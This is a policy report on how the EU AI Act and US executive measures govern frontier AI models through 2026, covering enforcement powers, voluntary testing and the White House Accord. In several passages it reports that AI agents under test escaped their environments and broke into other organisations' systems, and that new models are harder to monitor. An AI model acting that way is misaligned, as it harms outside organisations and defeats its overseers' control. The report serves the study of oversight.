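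Signing could have a practical effect on Mistral AI and IBM, which both promised a safety framework at Seoul but had not published one by late 2025. If either provides a model with systemic risk, it must now write a framework and give it to the AI Office, though it may not have to publish more than a summary.

Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories, but that does not show that they publicly refused.

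Kaplan's objection about scope has some merit, since outside evaluators and fixed reporting deadlines appear in the code but not in Article 55. But the article does require "state of the art" evaluation, and a company that rejects the code must still decide what that means in practice.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as Google, and must show that it meets them by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. It could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies Article 55 without any outside evaluator. The Commission might disagree, so Meta would have less certainty than a company that followed the code. xAI must also show by its own methods that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

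Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office was also lenient with signatories, treating those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can now enforce the duties on every provider, including through fines.

Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the Omnibus confirms that such codes give no presumption of compliance. An official European standard would give that presumption, and companies can rely on the code only until one appears. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance. A signatory can therefore expect the AI Office to check whether it follows the code, while a company that has not signed must first persuade the Commission that its own approach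 is good enough.

### Foreign, open-weight and older models

These duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission interprets this to cover first making the model available in the EU through a download, a cloud service, an app or an interface for other companies' software. According to a Commission Q&A, a developer that runs its own chatbot on its model is therefore covered even if it never sells the model separately. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there. A company can avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the EU, but it then gives up that market.

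Providers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk level have fewer obligations. They do not have to prepare the technical file or the information for downstream firms, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Commission adds that they must not charge for the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

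A model with systemic risk gets none of these exemptions, however open it is. Publishing the weights can make the safety duties harder to meet. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company distributes the model, including against people who retrain it to remove them. Under the code, a company may also have to withdraw a model if necessary, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. An open-weight developer therefore has to be more confident in its assessment before release than a company that can switch its model off.

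Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This group includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 if xAI offered it in Europe when it launched that July. Models that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 must comply from their first day. The transition period matters more for open-weight models, which can stay in use long after their developers stop working on them, than for services that companies replace every few months.

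## Can the EU make developers of the largest models comply?

The EU has the legal power to compel these developers but has only begun to use it. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test a model from the inside. The European Commission can fine a company and order it to withdraw a model. By 6 December the Commission had publicly done no more than question dozens of companies, though it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

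### From a question to a fine

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the EU designed to escalate in sequence, all backed by fines.

| Power | What the company faces | What comes first | Publicly used by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request for information (Article 91)** | It must answer questions or hand over documents | By the Commission's own policy, informal talks that have not settled the matter | Yes, from 24 August |
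| **Evaluation (Article 92)** | It must give access to the model | The AI Office consults the AI Board; it has too little information or is investigating a systemic risk | No |
| **Measures (Article 93)** | It must comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The AI Office identifies a breach or a serious systemic risk; talks with the company are optional | No |
| **Fine (Article 101)** | It pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission sends preliminary findings and hears the company | No |

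The Commission's first step is a formal request, which a company has a legal duty to answer. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only after that, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A false answer is riskier, because the grounds for a fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

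The AI Office must consult the member states' AI Board before evaluating a model. RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* allows an evaluation only if the information the Office has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the company complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the procedure for access, the Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers did. The British and American institutes needed developers' consent for their tests in 2024, but the Commission can fine a developer that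 refuses.

If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can tell the company to fix it and, in the most extreme case, take the model off the market. The Commission and the company may talk first. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed, which Christoph compares to how it settles competition cases. Binding commitments could remove a danger sooner than a contested order would, but only if they are specific enough to check.

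The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on a first look the company appears to have broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could in principle block a release. But it would have to learn of the danger before launch, and the Code of Practice lets a company send its Model Report on launch day.

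A fine takes longer. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In setting the amount, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The 3% ceiling exceeds €15 million for any company with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower ceiling for companies that withhold information or access, but the official text sets the same ceiling for every violation.

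The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission can therefore build a difficult case slowly without losing the right to bring it.

### What the AI Office has asked

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to learn from some of the most advanced developers:

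- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The questions were well chosen because model-weight security and outside testing had been weak points of the voluntary promises. But Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the request had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

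The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests about copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) likewise reported requests to dozens of companies. The duty to publish a summary is one of the easiest to police because anyone can check whether a company has done so. Yet a year after the duty began, many companies had published only a cursory summary or none, despite informal supervision.

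The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three ways the AI Office can learn about problems besides what providers tell it. Anyone can file a complaint about an AI system that the office supervises. People who work with a provider can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, which may be the office's best chance of learning about a dangerous model before launch. Firms that build products on somebody else's model can file a complaint against the model's provider, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before dropping the case.

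### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone hardened in September, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

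In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

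On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced any model evaluation, order or fine against any developer.

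Four months without a fine does not in itself show that enforcement is weak. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph believes they still changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to investigate. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter would follow much the same timetable.

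A harder question is whether the Act covers the two incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and Article 55 does cover risks that come from developing a model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute this reading. The EU maintains that its rules already give regulators the tools they need, but the legal experts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) question how far regulators' powers extend. A fine would probably bring the dispute before the Court of Justice, and a defeat there could leave the Commission with less authority over testing inside companies than it now claims.

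### Who does the work

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic launched three new models between them on one day in September. The Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for most outside evaluations of a model, so a unit of this size could not examine every important release in depth and has to choose among them.

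Christoph also considers the office badly understaffed, and points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act could draw on more people and on years of experience with competition law. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure covers more than evaluation, so it isn't directly comparable with the 36. The Digital Omnibus has meanwhile added to the office's work by making it supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

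Outside experts can make up part of the shortfall. The Act's scientific panel has 60 independent members, who held their first meeting in the summer of 2026. The Commission can appoint any of them without an open call to evaluate a model. It has also made Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, its lead scientific adviser on general-purpose models.

However, the rules on independence may shrink the pool of evaluators. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contract the evaluator has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution and does not automatically exclude anyone. But few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned by working with the developers.

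National authorities enforce the bans and transparency rules for most AI systems other than the largest models, and from December 2027 they will also enforce most of the high-risk rules. They do not supervise the largest models, so their delays do not weaken the AI Office's power over OpenAI or Google. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

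That count is a rough guide, because a country can name a contact point without hiring any investigators, or have a working authority that it has not yet notified. The delay still has consequences. If an employer uses banned emotion-recognition software from a small firm, a worker who wants to complain needs a national authority that is ready to act. The Commission warned in August that enforcement would depend on member states giving these authorities adequate resources.

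### How strict to be

The European Commission's "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It planned to intensify these after August and use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found supervision before August "very cooperative".

This approach is practical because a small office cannot pursue every company at once, and engineers may be more candid in a technical meeting than lawyers are in a formal reply. The Commission also promised more trust and fewer requests for information to companies that sign the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, but they are the two companies now facing possible proceedings. That is reassuring for anyone who feared the code would shield companies from enforcement, but it may give Meta one less reason to sign.

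The case for a tougher approach is that, in friendly talks, a regulator mostly learns what the company chooses to disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the backing of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its questions by using all its stronger powers where needed, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations,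 including computing power figures and test results.

Test results are easier to check than computing power, because an evaluator with access to the model can repeat the tests. The AI Office can quickly redo a developer's estimate of computing power, but it has to trust the numbers the developer used. To check those numbers, it would need records of the training run and perhaps bills from the data centre. The Commission can already demand documents, but it would need more people who can tell whether the records are complete.

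In its April 2026 response to the draft procedural rules, *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection for the security of models, and more legal certainty. The security concern deserves to be taken seriously because every evaluator with access to a model's weights is another person they could be stolen from. The final rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols and let companies challenge an expert's independence, but they still allow the Commission to demand the weights.

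The American government is the other source of resistance. Vice-President Vance had already spoken against over-regulation in Paris, and in November 2026, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article, the EU had not yet persuaded President Trump to support a global agreement on AI. Neither was an objection to a particular step by the AI Office. But most of the leading developers are American, so almost any serious case under these rules will set the Commission against an American company, and the Commission will have to weigh the American government's reaction when deciding whether to open a case.

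## How has the United States changed voluntary testing since 2024?

The United States has rebuilt its system of voluntary testing since 2024, but no federal law requires developers to test a model before releasing it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked American developers' main reporting duty. In June 2026, after Anthropic had built a model with unusual hacking skills, he signed an order inviting developers to show such models to the government early. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so it is hard to tell how free developers are to decline the invitation. That September, six companies promised him internal controls and outside audits.

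### Biden's reporting duty

At the end of 2024, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023, required any company training a very large model in the United States to tell the government its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and what its red-teaming had found. The order provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a general-purpose model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded the EU's threshold but not the order's. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order's threshold was 10^23.

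Biden based his order's reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, or to hold back one that did badly in a test. Neither creating the requirement nor ending it needed a vote in Congress. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

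The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US testing centre in August 2024 did not depend on the reporting duty, and the centre continued to operate after the change of president.

### The testing centre's new names and tasks

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and became the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, according to NIST (2025). SSTI, an American research and innovation organisation, reported that CAISI's tasks included writing AI security guidelines and making voluntary agreements with developers.

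Lutnick also gave the centre diplomatic work. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. A week before the announcement, Lutnick had described a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, and said "we're not going to regulate it".

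In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That was a fair reading as far as testing was concerned, but testing can conflict with the centre's task of resisting European rules. If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, European regulators could cite the finding to support those rules.

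*The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), a blog post from May 2026, reports that three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, later agreed to let the centre examine new models before release, mainly for cybersecurity and biological weapons risks. The post calls the centre a "federal gatekeeper", which overstates its power because no law lets it block a release. Meta was not in this group or the first.

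The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* begins much as it did in 2025, apart from the new term. The technical work has continued. The centre has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone do something they could not otherwise do.

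### Why the White House wanted to see models early

The administration changed its approach because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find software flaws very quickly and precisely. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, fifteen months after Trump set out to free the industry from government constraints.

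An early draft of the order, which Politico published on 22 May, would have given the government 90 days with a model. Trump had been due to sign it later that month but delayed after objections from the industry and from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, according to PPC Land. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. For companies that replace their models every few months, 90 days would have been a large part of a model's commercial life.

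### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order is White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government networks. Its third section deals with new models, and gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure that works as follows:

1. Agencies build a classified set of benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies in charge are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the country's electronic intelligence service, and CISA, which defends civilian networks.
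2. They use the benchmarks to set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
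5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model before everyone else.

The early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks and power companies, find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals use a similar model to look for them. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs.

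Suppose a developer wants to give a covered model to several banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could start testing it on 1 September, two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could allow only three days and stay within the terms of the order. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners and doesn't specify what happens if a developer releases a model straight to the public.

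The order defines a covered frontier model only by its cyber capabilities, so a model that gave very effective help with a biological weapon but was weak at hacking would not qualify. Its developer might still show it to the US testing centre under a separate agreement, but the order does not mention the centre. The order gives the centre's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role, although NIST led the government's work with developers in 2024. The law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI "a significant institutional choice".

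The section ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing the section as authority for a licensing system, but it doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Lawyers advised more caution. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden suggested that developers consider whether to allow up to 30 days for the government in their launch schedules. It also thought the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight. Ropes & Gray expected that companies that stayed out could face informal pressure, especially once their competitors joined.

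### Export controls and GPT-5.6

The US government has also applied formal pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality can hardly offer a controlled model to the public.

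Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI dropped its plan to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the change as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, concluded that the framework was voluntary "in name only" and that the government now had a licensing system without any law behind it. The two cases do not quite prove this, because OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate and two models are little evidence of a system. But OpenAI agreed after watching the government force a competitor's models off the market, so its agreement is weak evidence that developers cooperate by choice.

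The think tank also conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection was that one administration could make such decisions in secret, without clear authority from Congress. It pointed out that the same administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, which included a separate effort to label the company a supply-chain risk.

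### A framework nobody outside has read

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish the text. A White House official said that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the White House's AI framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right. They accepted that the government may have good reasons to keep some parts confidential, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also feared that competition would suffer if only the largest companies knew the rules, because smaller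 and open-source developers could not prepare for them.

A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. There was no sign of a published framework in early December.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed list of hacking tests would help attackers, and developers who knew the questions could train their models to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing trusted partners, the length of a typical review or the number of models the government has examined. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has examined every leading model since August or only a few.

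### The dispute over British access

The new American procedure soon affected testing in Britain. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK institute before release. Anthropic described the model in its announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

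*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

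The American argument makes some sense for a model that can break into computers, because each extra organisation that holds it before the flaws are repaired adds a risk of theft or misuse. But the UK institute was an odd partner to exclude, because it had already tested unreleased models from these two companies jointly with the Americans. Once a model is public, the institute can test it like anyone else, but its findings come too late to influence the launch.

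The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble at home. Neither the administration nor the companies had responded to requests for comment when The Straits Times published the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal was therefore a single newspaper's account, whereas a British official had confirmed the original request.

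Even if the Telegraph was right, the episode exposed a weakness in Britain's arrangement. The UK institute's access had always depended on developers' goodwill. In September it also depended on a foreign government, which could interrupt that access by making a request, without publishing a decision.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 White House commitments, are not among the six.

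The Accord followed a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had got out of their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported.

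The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes. The Accord set no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists all the dates.

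| Layer | What it should do | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment; stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
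| **External auditor** | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Unlike the June order, the Accord calls for controls that deal with biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and that apply while a company is still training a model. Covering training is useful because lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers the summer's incidents.

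The Accord also partly addresses an old complaint about the 2023 commitments, which did not specify who would check the companies. Under the Accord, an outside auditor should do so. But the company hires the auditor, who examines its controls and need not decide whether a particular model is fit for release. If the auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of what its AI agents do, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes it. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the government or the public, or to stop using the agents in the meantime.

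Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Those involved disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord's text is compatible with both views, since it says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

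The follow-up has been quicker than for most voluntary promises. The administration set up an AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. On 9 October, the task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement appears to be mandatory and goes further than the Accord, under which reports go to a company's own board. The pledges with deadlines are still voluntary, so a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken its promise to the president but will not be fined.

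### Speed, secrecy and independence

The US government had a working test procedure about four months after Mythos was announced, whereas the EU took more than five years to get from a draft law to the power to enforce its rules on large models. If a developer cooperates, American officials may also see a dangerous model much earlier than European officials do. They can have it for 30 days before the first partners get access, while the EU's Code of Practice lets a company send its test results on launch day.

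The government also brings knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. That is a good reason to involve the NSA in testing for hacking skills, but a weaker reason to keep government access to models voluntary, because officials would have the same expertise if a law required developers to cooperate.

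The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, was least sure that developers would cooperate, though cooperation is supposed to be the main advantage of a voluntary system. In July it warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that government systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would attract hackers.

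The June order sets no penalty for a developer that declines testing. The administration can use export controls, as it did with Anthropic, but these are a drastic response to a missed test. The American government lacks the EU's intermediate steps, such as inspections and fines, so it may either tolerate a refusal or shut down a product. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Such a law would make the government's threat more credible and limit its use.

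Secrecy makes the lack of legal limits more serious, because favouritism would be hard to detect. The same think tank imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuses the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The administration also helps decide when OpenAI's models reach the public. Published criteria would protect both the administration and OpenAI from suspicion.

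The independence of the testers is also in doubt. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the US testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre was never fully independent of the government, since it has always been part of a department run by a cabinet member. But it belongs to a standards agency whose work depends on a reputation for neutral measurement. Informal reporting to the White House gives other governments and rival companies a reason to question that neutrality, though it does not show that anyone has altered a result.

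The Federation of American Scientists sees a similar problem at the NSA, whose director helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The organisation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is practical because these centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities, but it would add time to a review limited to 30 days. The assessors would also be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the centres it names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

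## What happens to one new model under all these rules?

In September 2024, an American company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and release it worldwide without any AI law requiring it to test the model or tell a government about it. By December 2026, EU law required both. American law still requires little of this company, because the new state laws on frontier models apply only above 10^26 operations, twice the number used to train this model.

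The fictional company in this example earns $10 billion a year and has made the same promises as OpenAI and Anthropic: the White House and Seoul commitments, an agreement with the US testing centre and, by 2026, the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord. Its model is capable enough to count as a frontier model at both dates. Two weeks after the model's release, criminals use it to break into a Spanish power company and wreck control equipment worth €40 million, but nobody is hurt.

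| Stage | | September 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Required | Nothing | EU: secure the model and reduce risks from developing it, though lawyers dispute how far this reaches |
| | Promised | Protect the weights; assess risks during training "as appropriate" | The same, plus the Accord's internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |
| | Who learns | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, apart from the notification below |
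| **Notification** | Required | Nothing | EU: notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations |
| | Promised | Nothing specific | Nothing; the company may ask the US government whether its model is "covered" |
| | Who learns | Nobody | The Commission; US agencies if the company asks |
| **Testing** | Required | Nothing | EU: evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
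| | Promised | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders; access for the US testing centre | Independent evaluators under the code; access for the US testing centre |
| | Who learns | The US testing centre; the UK institute if invited | The evaluators and the US testing centre; the NSA if the company offers a covered model; the UK institute if invited |
| **Release** | Required | Nothing | EU: technical file, copyright policy, training-data summary, information for firms that build on the model |
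| | Promised | Publish a report; withhold the model if its risks are intolerable | The same, plus a Model Report to the AI Office by launch day |
| | Who learns | The public, as far as the company publishes | The AI Office gets the test results; the public gets the training-data summary and what the company chooses to add |
| **Incident** | Required | Nothing | EU: report "without undue delay"; US: report security incidents, according to the White House task force |
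| | Promised | Work towards sharing information about risks | First report to the AI Office within two days |
| | Who learns | Whoever the company tells | The AI Office and the US government |

"Required" here covers only rules written for AI. Other laws, such as those on data protection, applied at both dates.

### September 2024

The AI Act had been in force for a month, but its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another eleven months. President Biden's executive order required reports on very large training runs, but this model's run was only half the size that triggered reporting. The US government would have learned about the model through the agreement the company had signed with the US testing centre a few weeks earlier.

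The promise to withhold a dangerous model was weakest that autumn, because the company had until February 2025 to publish the framework containing its thresholds. Some developers already had such a framework, but a developer that had not yet written its thresholds could test the model thoroughly and have nothing to compare the results with.

After the attack in Spain, the company would have had no duty under AI law to tell anyone that the criminals had used its model. It had promised the White House that it would work towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, but the promise had no deadline or specific recipient.

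The early release date would still help the company today, because the EU's transition period for older models runs until August 2027. If criminals used the 2024 model for the same attack in December 2026, the company would not have to report it under the Act's rules for models, though a competitor that released an equally capable model in September 2025 would have to report the attack if its model were used the same way.

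### December 2026

The company must notify the Commission soon after it settles the size of the training run, since it then knows that the model will pass the EU's threshold. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if it discovers that a provider has not reported it. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, so the public may at least learn that the company has one, though the Commission may protect trade secrets.

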